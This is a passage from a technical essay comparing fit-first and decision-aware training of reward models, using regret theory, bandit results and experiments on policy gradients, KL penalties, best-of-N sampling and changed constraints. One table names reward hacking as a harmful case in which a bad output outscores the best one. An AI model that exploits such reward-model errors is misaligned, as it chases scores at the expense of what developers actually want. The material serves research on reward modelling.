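The other measure, $B_0$, concerns how noisy the estimates are. Suppose demand has fatter tails than the normal curve, but the right order is still 0.97 above the mean. Both methods then reach the right order eventually, so $\delta$ is zero. But the average of fat-tailed data fluctuates more than the normal model implies, so fit-first training may lose its advantage in efficiency.

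The 2025 paper captures this by comparing four quantities under the true and fitted distributions: the curvature of the expected log-likelihood, the variance of its gradient, and the same two properties of the cost. $B_0$ is an upper bound on the difference in each quantity, and on the difference in the curvature of the true cost between $\theta_{\text{fit}}$ and $\theta_{\text{dec}}$. If the family contains the true distribution, $\delta$ is zero and $B_0$ can be zero too.

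The next step is to split the regret by how quickly each part shrinks with data. For either method, let $\bar\theta$ be the parameter it reaches with unlimited data and $\hat\theta$ its estimate from $n$ observations. Then

$$R(w_{\hat\theta}) \approx \underbrace{v_0(w_{\bar\theta}) - v_0(w^*)}_{\text{constant}} \;+\; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta v_0(w_{\bar\theta})\,(\hat\theta-\bar\theta)}_{\text{order } 1/\sqrt{n}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac12(\hat\theta-\bar\theta)^\top \nabla_{\theta\theta} v_0(w_{\bar\theta})\,(\hat\theta-\bar\theta)}_{\text{order } 1/n}.$$

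The constant, or zeroth-order, term is $\kappa_{\text{fit}}$ for fitting first and $\kappa_{\text{dec}}$ for decision-aware training, which is at least as good by definition. Decision-aware training is also at least as good in the first-order term, which vanishes because $\theta_{\text{dec}}$ minimizes the true cost and the gradient there is zero. At $\theta_{\text{fit}}$ the gradient is generally not zero, so random errors in the estimate raise or lower the regret in proportion to their size. Elmachtoub and colleagues call these two advantages a "universal double benefit" because they hold for every model family that meets the paper's conditions.

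For average regret, only the constant term clearly favors decision-aware training. The first-order term averages out to zero in the limit, so it makes the regret of fit-first training less predictable but not larger on average. That unpredictability matters to a planner who fears unusually large losses.

The second-order term does not always favor the same method. In a well-specified family it favors fit-first training, for the reasons given above. The 2025 paper proves that it still does under slight misspecification, as long as $B_0$ is small compared with the lead fit-first training would have if the fitted distribution were true.

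The full comparison then depends on the level of regret $t$ that a planner wants to avoid. Between $\kappa_{\text{dec}}$ and $\kappa_{\text{fit}}$, decision-aware training wins decisively. As data accumulate, fit-first training becomes almost certain to exceed $t$ and decision-aware training almost certain to stay below it. For much larger regrets the order can reverse. If fit-first training leads in the second-order term, it has the lighter tail, up to a statistical error, whenever

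$$t > \kappa_{\text{dec}} + \Big(1 + \frac{\tau_6}{\tau_1}\Big)\delta.$$

Here $\tau_6$ measures the size of fit-first training's second-order term, and $\tau_1$ measures its advantage over decision-aware training in that term. Neither $\kappa_{\text{fit}}$ nor this threshold is always larger than the other.

Statistical error limits what this last result can establish. For a fixed $t$ above the threshold, the chance that regret exceeds $t$ soon becomes tiny for both methods as $n$ grows, while the error terms shrink only about as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bound can therefore separate the methods only for regrets within roughly $1/n$ of $\kappa_{\text{dec}}$, which requires $\delta$ to be about that small too. Elmachtoub and colleagues regard the advantage of fit-first training in misspecified families as relatively minor and confined to restrictive conditions.

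Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, study nearly well-specified model families. They prove that choosing between fitting first and training for the decision means trading bias (error in the decision that more data would not remove) against variance (error due to limited data), and that the balance depends on the degree of misspecification. They also derive formulas for the bias, which identify some directions in which a model can be wrong without affecting the decision.

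### How much data it takes

The following numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. Suppose the average regret after $n$ observations is

$$\text{fit-first: } \kappa + \delta + \frac{2}{n}, \qquad \text{decision-aware: } \kappa + \frac{5}{n},$$

where $\kappa$ is the regret that neither method can remove. The averages are equal when $\delta = 3/n$, or $n = 3/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, fit-first training is better below 300 observations and decision-aware training is better above.

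| Observations | Fit-first regret above κ | Decision-aware regret above κ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0300 | 0.0500 |
| 300 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| 1,000 | 0.0120 | 0.0050 |
| 10,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0005 |

Switching to decision-aware training would increase avoidable regret by two thirds at 100 observations and reduce it by 95 percent at 10,000. If $\delta$ were 0.001, the point at which switching starts to reduce regret would move to 3,000 observations.

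Every reward model may be misspecified, but because of the crossover, that does not settle which method is better for a given amount of data. A developer would need to know how $\delta$ compares with the extra noise of decision-aware training, and $\delta$ depends on the ground truth.

A larger model usually has a smaller $\delta$, since it can come closer to the truth, but it also has more parameters to estimate, which tends to increase the terms that shrink with $n$. Both effects move the crossover toward larger datasets. The added estimation error can also make a larger model worse overall. Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023) caution that a correctly specified model with many parameters may do worse on limited data than a small misspecified one.

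### Experiments with stock and portfolios

The 2025 paper is theoretical, so the numerical evidence comes from the 2023 paper. Elmachtoub and colleagues simulated planning problems in which they knew the true distribution and could compute the regret exactly. Most of the simulations concern a shop that orders several products, with a cost of 5 for each unit short and 1 for each unit left over. Demand for product $j$ is normal with a mean of $3j$ and a standard deviation of 1. The model sets the mean demand for product $j$ to $j\theta$ and has to learn only $\theta$.

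A simulation test of stochastic dominance used two products, a correct model and 500 datasets for each sample size. It measured how often $n$ times the regret exceeded 0.5, 1 and 1.5, along with its first three moments. Fit-first training gave the smallest moments even in small samples, and the tail probabilities followed the predicted order.

They then compared correct and incorrect models on datasets of 10 to 50 observations, with 50 repetitions for most designs:

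| Problem | Truth | Incorrect model |
|---|---|---|
| Five products | Standard deviation 1 for each | Standard deviations 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 |
| Five products, total order at most 40 | Standard deviation 1 for each | Standard deviation $1 + 0.9j$ |
| One product, demand depends on two features | Normal demand | Uniform demand starting at zero |
| Two assets | Standard deviations 3 and 6 | The same values swapped |

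The problem with features needed larger samples, and the one with assets had 100 repetitions. In every case, fit-first training had lower regret when the model was correct, and decision-aware training had lower regret when it was incorrect. But the models in the last column are badly wrong, so we can infer little from these comparisons about model families that are nearly right.

For the five products without a limit, decision-aware training removes only a tenth of the limiting regret left by fit-first training. One can calculate these regrets directly from the design. The lowest possible average cost is about 7.5, to which fit-first training adds about 7.6 and decision-aware training about 6.8. Decision-aware training can lower $\theta$ to offset the inflated standard deviations, but $\theta$ moves the orders for all five products together, so the correction that suits the first product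 would leave the fifth badly understocked.

A further experiment varied the degree of misspecification by setting the assumed standard deviation for product $j$ to $\gamma + (1-\gamma)(6-j)$. The model is correct at $\gamma = 1$ and matches the first incorrect model in the table at $\gamma = 0$. Fit-first training did better than training for the decision when $\gamma$ was close to 1, but this gradually reversed as $\gamma$ moved away from 1. With the more misspecified models, the regret of both methods stopped falling as the sample grew.

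The crossover predicts this gradual change. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a similar calculation gives $\delta \approx 0.04$. The terms that shrink with data are roughly $0.75/n$ for fit-first training and $1.67/n$ for decision-aware training, so the average regrets should cross at a little over 20 observations. This suggests that, for a model with only one parameter, even moderate misspecification can favor decision-aware training with little data.

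### What the proofs assume

The inequality between $\kappa_{\text{fit}}$ and $\kappa_{\text{dec}}$ requires almost no assumptions. The claims about how fast each method learns, and therefore about where any crossover occurs, depend on several assumptions that reward models may not meet.

The planner has to know the cost function, whereas developers who train reward models do not know the ground-truth reward.

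The theorems require the observations to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and they measure regret on that same distribution. Developers break this condition when they collect comparisons in rounds, each using outputs from the latest policy, because the data in later rounds depend on earlier estimates.

The expansion of regret in powers of $1/\sqrt{n}$ requires the decision to change smoothly with the parameters. It therefore does not apply to the choice between actions A and B, which jumps when $\theta$ crosses zero, although the limiting inequality still applies. A policy trained with a KL penalty varies smoothly with the scores, so it fits the theory better. As $\beta$ shrinks, however, small changes in score produce larger changes in the policy, and the approximation may need much more data to become accurate.

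Each method also needs a unique best parameter, which neural networks often lack because many settings of their weights compute the same function. Elmachtoub and colleagues note that their conditions for the well-specified case imply that the model has no more parameters than the decision has dimensions. The finite-sample bounds in the 2025 paper are also impractical for large models. One error term is proportional to $q^{9/4}/\sqrt{n}$, where $q$ is the number of parameters. With 100 parameters, this factor falls below 1 only after a billion observations.

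Finally, the theorems assume that the training procedure finds the best parameters almost exactly. The 2023 paper's results about learning speed hold only if the optimization error shrinks faster than $1/n$. This condition is demanding for decision-aware training. With actions A and B, the regret is 1 for every positive $\theta$ and 0 for every negative one, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, and gradient descent starting at the fit-first value of 0.4 would never move.

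Liu describes the usual workaround, which is to train on a surrogate loss that is easier to optimize than the regret. But the surrogate may have its minimum at a different parameter from $\theta_{\text{dec}}$, in which case decision-aware training is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as fit-first training.

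## Errors in a reward model that do not change behavior

A reward model can be wrong by a wide margin and still lead to the best available behavior. Its misspecification is decision-irrelevant if the optimizer makes the same choice from the fitted scores as it would from the ground-truth reward. For an optimizer that picks the highest-scoring output, this only requires that

$$\arg\max_y r_\theta(x,y) = \arg\max_y r^*(x,y)$$

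for every prompt $x$. The scores can be far too high or too low, and the order below the top can be wrong. If fit-first training ends at such a model, its regret is zero. The decision gap $\delta$ is then zero as well, and decision-aware training has nothing to improve. How much premise 3 matters depends on how common these errors are.

### Large errors with no regret

Banerjee and Gopalan's *Bad Values but Good Behavior* gives an example with two actions. A reward model with one parameter scores action 1 at $3\theta$ and action 2 at $\theta$, while the true rewards are 20 and 3. No $\theta$ matches both, because action 1 calls for 6.67 and action 2 for 3. With $n_1$ noiseless ratings of action 1 and $n_2$ of action 2, least squares gives

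$$\hat\theta = \frac{3\cdot 20\,n_1 + 3\,n_2}{9n_1+n_2}.$$

This is a weighted average of 6.67 and 3, so it is positive for any mix of ratings. Action 1 always scores higher, which is correct.

If action 2 is instead worth 18, the least-squares estimate is a weighted average of 6.67 and 18, and action 1, the better action, still always wins. With equal numbers of ratings, $\hat\theta$ is 7.8 and the scores are 23.4 and 7.8, so the estimated gap between the actions is 15.6, while the true gap is 2. Every choice of $\theta$ leaves at least one score off by 8.5 or more, which is over four times the true gap.

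In the earlier example with actions A and B, fitting the two rewards required parameters of opposite sign, 1 and −2, so the share of ratings for each action decided which action the system chose. Banerjee and Gopalan define a robust region as the set of true rewards for which the best action gets the highest fitted score under every possible mix of data. For a linear model with $d$ parameters, it is enough to check the fits that match the rewards of $d$ actions exactly, because every other weighted least-squares fit is an average of these. For two actions with features 3 and 1, the region consists of the rewards with $\mu_1 > \mu_2 > 0$ or $\mu_1 < \mu_2 < 0$.

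The size of the error does not determine whether a problem is in the region. If the true rewards of actions 1 and 2 are 20 and −1, some $\theta$ predicts both to within 5.75, and the rewards differ by 21. But if the dataset has more than 60 ratings of action 2 for every rating of action 1, $\hat\theta$ is negative and the system picks the wrong action.

Even the zero point of the scale matters. Subtracting 19 from the rewards of 20 and 18 leaves 1 and −1, which express the same preference, but the system now picks action 2 whenever it has more than three times as many ratings as action 1. Comparisons avoid this problem because a constant added to both rewards cancels, but the mix of comparisons can still matter. In the toy case of short, medium and long answers, comparing only short with medium answers would give $\theta = 1$, and comparing only medium with long answers would give $\theta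 = -3$.

### Learning from one's own choices

Banerjee and Gopalan also study algorithms that gather data by acting. One is $\varepsilon$-greedy, which usually takes the action with the highest fitted score but acts at random with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. Another is LinUCB, which takes the action whose reward could plausibly be the highest given the data so far. For true rewards inside the robust region and away from its boundary, the total regret of both algorithms over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per round tends to zero. For $\varepsilon$-greedy, the bound does not depend on the size of the misspecification.

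Worst-case results look much less favorable. For any error $\rho$, some rewards within $\rho$ of the model family make LinUCB's total regret over $T$ rounds grow in proportion to $\rho T$, so its average regret per round does not fall to zero. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2020) recounts that finding a near-optimal action can require trying almost all of them, even if a linear model approximates every reward closely. It also proves that a learner can always find an action within roughly $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ of the best by trying only a few, where $\varepsilon$ is here the approximation error and $d$ the number of features. With an error of 0.01 and 100 features, that is about 0.1, ignoring constants. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) studies a condition between these extremes, in which the permitted error for an action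 shrinks as its reward gets closer to that of the best action.

These results are consistent, since some rewards close to the family cause lasting regret and some far from it cause none. The theorems do not establish which case is typical of reward models for language.

Acting on a wrong model can also hide its error. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes Thompson sampling, in which a decision-maker draws one of several models at random, according to their current probabilities, and acts as if it were true. Suppose a shop earns 1 per week at a low price and 2 at a high price. One model predicts 1 and 0, and the other predicts −1 and 2. Each model is right about the price it recommends and wrong by 2 about the other.

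Sales at either price then support the model that recommends that price, so the shop eventually settles on one model, partly by chance. The error costs nothing if the shop settles on the second model, but with the first it loses 1 every week and sees no evidence of a mistake. Developers could have the same problem if they collect comparisons only on outputs that their current policy favors.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

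An error that doesn't affect one optimizer can greatly affect another. Banerjee and Gopalan describe a family of reward models that always score actions almost equally. Suppose the scores for two actions must differ by exactly 0.014, in either direction. If the true rewards are 100 and 0, fitting on equal amounts of data for each action gives scores of 50.007 and 49.993. These are off by almost 50 but in the right order, so an optimizer that picks the higher-scoring action earns 100. A policy trained with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that chooses each action half the time would stay close to the reference and earn about 50.

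Policy gradient training has its own sensitivities, which Shang and colleagues work out for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. Each output has a logit, a number that sets its probability relative to the others. If the outputs share no features, the logit $\ell(y)$ of an output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r_\theta(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. An output's logit grows if it scores above that average, and it grows faster the more often the policy already produces the output. From this, Shang and colleagues derive the following categories:

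| Effect of the error | Condition |
|---|---|
| Benign | The misjudged output scores below the policy's initial average and is not the best output |
| Benign | The policy is very unlikely to produce the misjudged output at the start |
| Beneficial | A mediocre output, initially more likely than the best one, gets a low score |
| Harmful | A bad output scores higher than the best one, which can cause reward hacking |
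| Harmful | A bad output, initially more likely than the best one, scores above the initial average but below the best output |

The conditions for benign errors have limits. A low-scoring output can still become more likely if it shares features with high-scoring ones. And the guarantee for unlikely outputs weakens quickly as training goes on. To keep the policy within a distance $\epsilon$ of the one that correct rewards would produce up to time $T$, the misjudged outputs must start with a total probability of at most

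$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error in their rewards and $B$ the largest length of a feature vector. If $B$ is 1, each additional unit of training time divides the permitted probability by about 22,000. This bound may be very conservative, but it offers no protection against an optimizer that runs for long enough.

### How underrating an output can help

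The beneficial errors are the most surprising of these. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and three bad ones −1 each. In one setting, the policy starts with a probability of 0.05 for the best output, 0.5 for the mediocre one and 0.15 for each bad one. If the reward model is exactly right, training goes as follows:

1. The average score is $0.05 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.45 = 0$. The logit of the best output grows at a rate of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, and that of the mediocre output at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, eight times as fast.
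2. Because probabilities sum to one, the best output becomes less likely at first, even though it has the highest score.
3. The mediocre output takes over and the average score approaches 0.8. Once the bad outputs have almost disappeared and the best output is down to 1 percent, its logit grows at only about $0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002$.

The policy eventually recovers, but this can take a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average score starts at −0.9, and only the best output scores above it. Its logit grows at $0.05 \times 1.9 = 0.095$, and its probability rises from the beginning.

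Let $p$ be the initial probability of the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that getting close to the best reward takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ when the scores are correct, and at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ when the mediocre output is underrated. The difference between these times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. The ratio of the two bounds grows much more slowly, by a factor of only 1.7 when $p$ falls a thousandfold, though the actual times may differ more. For the rewards above, the theorem also requires $p$ to be below about one in a million, but the simulations show the delay when $p$ is between 5 and 15 percent.

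Underrating a mediocre output can make the policy less likely to learn the best one. If the two share many features, learning to produce one makes the other more likely. In extreme cases, the policy may reach the best output only if the mediocre one earns some reward.

Shang and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each constraint, and the other gave credit only for satisfying both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, the half-credit reward could lead it to learn only the easier one. The all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both in about half of the runs. In the rest it learned neither, because this reward depended on the model producing fully correct answers often enough during training. When the constraints started out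 about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

### Errors among the highest scores

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for a policy with a KL penalty, errors among the best responses matter most. Suppose the true rewards of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, like percentiles. The reward model replaces each true reward $r^*$ with a score $f(r^*)$, and these scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the model only rearranges the scores.

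As the scores have the same distribution whatever $f$ is, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference depends only on $\beta$. Its average true reward is

$$V = \int_0^1 g(s)\,w(s)\,ds, \qquad w(s) = \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)},$$

where $g(s)$ is the true reward of a response that scores $s$. The weight $w(s)$ grows exponentially with the score. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy devotes 63 percent of its probability to the tenth of responses with the highest scores and less than 1 percent to the lower-scoring half.

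A correct reward model gives $V = 0.90$ at this $\beta$. Reversing the order of the scores within the top tenth lowers $V$ by 0.010, while reversing it within the bottom tenth lowers $V$ by about a millionth. Zhang and colleagues also show that a reward model that ranks only the top responses correctly can be nearly as good as a perfect one if the policy moves far enough from the reference. If a reward model ranks the top tenth correctly and reverses everything else, $V$ is only 0.64 at $\beta = 0.1$ but 0.94 at $\beta = 0.03$, where a perfect model gives 0.97.

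This result depends heavily on the assumption that the reward model only rearranges scores. Under that assumption, if it scores every excellent response correctly, no high scores are left for bad responses. But a real reward model could rank the excellent responses perfectly and still give a few terrible ones higher scores. Mistakes confined to the top tenth are also fairly mild, since the policy still chooses among good responses, but swapping the scores of the best and worst tenths would lower $V$ by 0.57 at $\beta = 0.1$. The formula therefore supports a slightly different conclusion, that developers should worry most about the responses the reward model scores highest, whether or not they are good.

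Best-of-N sampling is similarly sensitive. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers scores that follow one normal curve for correct answers and another for wrong ones. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, taking more samples helps at first and then hurts. Wrong answers catch up at roughly

$$N^* = e^{a^2/(2b^2)}$$

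samples, where $a$ is the difference between the two mean scores and $b$ the difference between the two standard deviations. With a difference of 1 in the means and 0.5 in the standard deviations, $N^*$ is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the top scores matter, using rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by looking for differences between pairs of strong answers. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs from the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from several leading models. A smaller model checked answers against the criteria, and the resulting scores were used as rewards to train Qwen3-8B-Base. The table gives the trained model's win rate on health questions against Qwen3-8B,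 a stronger version of the same model. It also shows how accurately the rubrics predicted GPT-4.1's preferences between two responses from Qwen3-8B and between two from the base model, with ties counted as errors.

| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Accuracy, stronger model's responses | Accuracy, base model's responses | Win rate, health |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
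| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The rubric from the great pair was less accurate on the base model's responses but more accurate on the stronger model's, and it led to a better policy. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because the win rate rose while accuracy on the stronger model's responses fell slightly.

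GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1 rather than with people. But the trained model also scored higher on HealthBench, whose criteria come from experts, with the diverse pairs (0.351) than with the initial rubrics (0.300). In longer training runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained with the diverse pairs maintained their performance much longer.

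### What remains of premise 3

Where errors do not change behavior, developers do no worse by fitting the reward model first, and with little data they may do better. If the two actions worth 20 and 18 each have 25 ratings with a standard deviation of 10, decision-aware training picks the worse action about 24 percent of the time, because it chooses the sign of $\theta$ whose action has the higher average rating. Fit-first training almost never picks the worse action, because the model's false assumption that action 1 is worth three times as much as action 2 happens to favor the better action.

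A defender of decision-aware training can reply that this was luck. If the true rewards for actions 1 and 2 are 18 and 20, fit-first training gives scores of 22.2 and 7.4, close to the earlier 23.4 and 7.8. The reward model again underrates action 2 by more than 10 points, but now the system always picks the worse action. Developers cannot use the robust region to tell these cases apart, because they would need to know which action is best to check whether the true rewards are in it. They have to find out how good the chosen action is, which is a decision-aware criterion.

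This reply is right about evaluation, but it does not show that developers need a decision-aware training loss. They can fit the reward model first and then check the outputs that the optimizer selects. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes such a check for best-of-N sampling. The check needs labeled outcomes, and it measures errors among the highest-scoring answers to predict how many samples are safe. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts how strongly selection favors high scores using only the shape of their distribution. This requires no labels, but it cannot show whether the top-scoring answers are good. If a check finds a problem, better data may be enough to fix it. Zhang and colleagues improved their rewards by studying stronger answers, without training through the optimizer.

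Errors that improve the policy make a stronger case for the defender. The theorems of Elmachtoub and colleagues assume that the planner always finds the best decision for a given model. Policy gradient training can stall before it finds the best policy, so a deliberately wrong reward model may produce a better policy in the available time than the ground-truth reward would. Exact fit is therefore the wrong target for a limited optimizer, even when it is achievable, and the argument no longer needs premise 1.

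Such a reward model is useful only as long as the policy can find the best output. Suppose the best output becomes unavailable in the example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. With correct scores, the policy would learn to give the mediocre output and earn close to 0.8. But if the reward model underrates the mediocre output, it scores every remaining output −1, so training has no effect and the policy keeps earning a true reward of about −0.05.

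## Dependence on the options available and on the optimizer

A reward model chosen for the behavior it induces can fail when an option is removed, and adding an option can do more damage. In the earlier example, actions A and B have features $x$ of 1 and −1 and true rewards of 1 and 2, and the reward model is $r_\theta(x) = \theta x$. Least squares on lopsided ratings gave $\theta = 0.4$, while decision-aware training gave a negative $\theta$. Suppose the system can also take an action C, with a feature of −2 and a true reward of −10.

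| | A | B | C | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2 | −10 | B | 0 |
| Score with θ = 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | A | 1 |
| Score with θ = −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | C | 12 |

Every negative $\theta$ makes the system pick C, because it gives C twice the score of B. If the developer repeats decision-aware training with all three actions, $\theta$ becomes positive and the system picks A. No value of $\theta$ makes it pick B any more, since B's feature lies between those of A and C. The decision gap $\delta$ falls from 1 with two actions to 0 with three.

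Least squares can also lead to C, so the decision-aware loss is not the only cause. With equal numbers of ratings of A and B, least squares gave $\theta = -0.5$, which leads to C. The model with an intercept, $1.5 - 0.5x$, also leads to C, because it matches the rewards of A and B exactly but gives C a score of 2.5. The value 0.4 was safe only because A and B happened to be rated unequally often. An advantage of fitting is that a few ratings of C correct the error. In the model without an intercept, with A and B rated equally often, one rating of C for every 40 ratings of A and B combined brings $\theta$ up to zero, and a higher proportion makes it positive.

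### What a KL penalty does to the target

The best reward model also depends on how the optimizer uses the scores. Go back to A and B, and let the optimizer apply a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ with a reference policy that takes each action half the time. The resulting policy takes B with probability

$$\pi_\theta(B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2\theta/\beta}},$$

and its true value is $1 + \pi_\theta(B)$. If the developer trains $\theta$ for true value alone, this keeps rising as $\theta$ falls, so $\theta$ runs off to minus infinity. Only the ratio $\theta/\beta$ affects the policy, and a reward model with large enough scores therefore cancels any penalty. Developers who included the penalty to protect something they do not measure, such as readable prose, would lose that protection.

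Suppose instead that the developer trains $\theta$ to maximize true value minus the penalty. The best policy by that standard takes B and A in the ratio $e^{1/\beta}$ to 1, while the policy trained on the reward model takes them in the ratio $e^{-2\theta/\beta}$ to 1. The ratios match at $\theta = -0.5$ for every $\beta$, because the reward model's scores then differ by 1, as the true rewards do. At $\beta = 1$, this policy takes B 73 percent of the time and earns 1.73 with a penalty of 0.11. As $\theta$ goes to minus infinity, the policy's earnings approach 2 and its penalty approaches 0.69, which is better on true value alone but worse once the penalty is subtracted.

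With C available as well, and a reference policy that takes each action a third of the time, the best $\theta$ satisfies

$$\theta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\theta}(x, r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\theta}(x)}.$$

This is the slope of the line that best fits the true rewards when each action is weighted by how often the policy takes it. With only A and B, the weights made no difference because a line can pass through any two points. With three actions the weights matter, and the best $\theta$ is about 2.55 at $\beta = 10$, 1.21 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.24 at $\beta = 0.1$.

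Which reward model induces the best behavior depends on the options available, the optimizer and exactly what the developer counts as good behavior. If any of these changes, a different reward model may be best, even if human values stay the same.

### Changed constraints

In *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, the operations researchers Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained models to predict costs or values for three planning problems, then changed the constraints without changing how the costs or values arose. They compared plain squared-error fitting with several decision-aware methods, including a new one called PEAR.

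The shortest-path problem used a grid of 25 junctions and 40 roads. Training routes ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, and test routes ran from the bottom left to the top right, with the vertical roads reversed. In the knapsack problem, the planner chose among 100 items with a limit on their total weight. The limit was 50 percent of the combined weight of all items in training and 30, 70 or 90 percent in testing. Both problems used linear models although the true relationship was a polynomial, of degree 8 in the hardest version. The portfolio problem used returns on large American stocks from 2010 to 2024. Training allowed only ordinary holdings, and the tests also allowed short selling, which means betting that a stock will fall.

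The table shows regret before and after each change, as a percentage of the value of the best decisions. The synthetic problems use degree 8.

| Change | Squared error | PEAR | Other decision-aware methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, new direction | 15.4 → 14.0 | 4.2 → 21.4 | 4.4–14.8 → 31.1–123.4 |
| Knapsack, limit cut to 30% | 2.3 → 4.3 | 0.4 → 1.6 | 0.8–1.4 → 2.0–7.2 |
| Knapsack, limit raised to 90% | 2.3 → 2.7 | 0.4 → 1.2 | 0.8–1.4 → 3.1–5.4 |
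| Portfolio, short positions up to 100% | 90.8 → 138.3 | 85.4 → 153.4 | 87.4–87.9 → 162.4–167.6 |

Squared-error fitting held up best in the shortest-path and portfolio problems. In the shortest-path problem, PEAR's regret went from less than a third of squared error's before the change to 1.5 times squared error's afterwards. The ranking also reversed when the polynomial had only degree 2. Squared error's regret stayed at 0.14 percent, while that of SPO+, a widely used decision-aware method, rose from 0.12 to 9.4 percent.

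The knapsack results were the opposite under the tighter limit, where squared error did worse than all but one of the decision-aware methods. Under the looser limit, it beat all of them except PEAR. The portfolio evidence is the weakest of the three, because regrets above 100 percent mean none of the models predicted returns well enough to be very useful.

Lee and colleagues also derive a formula that helps to explain the pattern. If $c$ is the vector of true costs and $\hat c$ the prediction, the gradient of the regret is

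$$\nabla_{\hat c}\, R = P_H(\hat c - c).$$

The matrix $P_H$ removes the part of the prediction error that the constraints make irrelevant and rescales the rest. The formula holds when the planner's objective is curved and a small change in costs does not alter which constraints bind. For the two problems whose objectives are not curved, Lee and colleagues add a small quadratic term during training.

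Suppose a route-planning model overestimates the cost of every road into one junction by 10 and underestimates the cost of every road out of it by 10. Each route through the junction still has the right total, so decision-aware training does not penalize the error. If the vertical roads then reverse direction, a route that enters from the left and leaves upward uses two overestimated roads, and its predicted cost is 20 too high. A route that enters from below and leaves to the right uses two underestimated roads, and its predicted cost is 20 too low. Squared-error fitting would have reduced the errors on individual roads before the reversal.

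In the knapsack problem, more of the errors remain harmless when the weight limit changes. For example, doubling every predicted value leaves the choice of items the same under any limit. This fits the finding that PEAR had a higher prediction error than squared-error fitting at degree 8 (188 against 139) but much less regret at all four limits. A decision-aware model therefore keeps working after a change if the errors it was free to make are also irrelevant to the new decision. Giving a language model a new tool or allowing it longer answers is a change of this kind, and nobody has a formula for which errors would then matter.

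### Changed preferences

Sharma, Gottesman and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, studied changes in people's preferences. Unlike in reward modeling, the reward is known, and the learner fits a simplified model of the environment, which an agent uses to plan. The reward is a weighted sum $R_w = \sum_k w_k R_k$, where the weights $w$ express preferences, for example between shrinking a tumor and sparing the patient side effects.

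Decision-aware training chooses the environment model whose plans earn the most reward under the reward weights used in training. Usually many models do equally well under those weights, but they can perform very differently under others. In one task, an underpowered car had to rock its way out of a valley, and the training weights were 0.95 on reaching the goal quickly and 0.05 on saving fuel. When the weight on speed was 0.94, one decision-aware model performed well and another performed very poorly. In tests that penalized fuel use more heavily, the decision-aware models failed to reach the goal.

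In a second task, an agent slides 1.5 units per step in one direction and 5 in another, but its model uses a single step size for both. The training reward depends only on the first direction, so decision-aware training settles near 1.5 and leaves the error in the second direction uncorrected. Under other preferences the second direction matters too, and a large penalty begins at 13 units in that direction. An agent that plans with too small a step size slides farther than it predicted and incurs the penalty.

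Sharma and colleagues use the surplus of good solutions to choose one that transfers. Let $L_w(\theta)$ be a measure of how far the plans made with model $\theta$ fall short of optimal under weights $w$, and $J_{\bar w}(\theta)$ their return under the training weights $\bar w$. The robust method solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[L_w(\theta)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\bar w}(\theta) \ge \delta_0,$$

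where the average runs over the preferences that might arise and $\delta_0$ is the lowest acceptable training return. In a cancer simulator, they set $\delta_0$ to 95, 98 or 100 percent of what ordinary decision-aware training achieved. Even at 100 percent, the robust model did better on average across preferences. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, its plans reduced tumor diameter by about 35 percent, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary decision-aware model. With more doses both reached about 50 percent.

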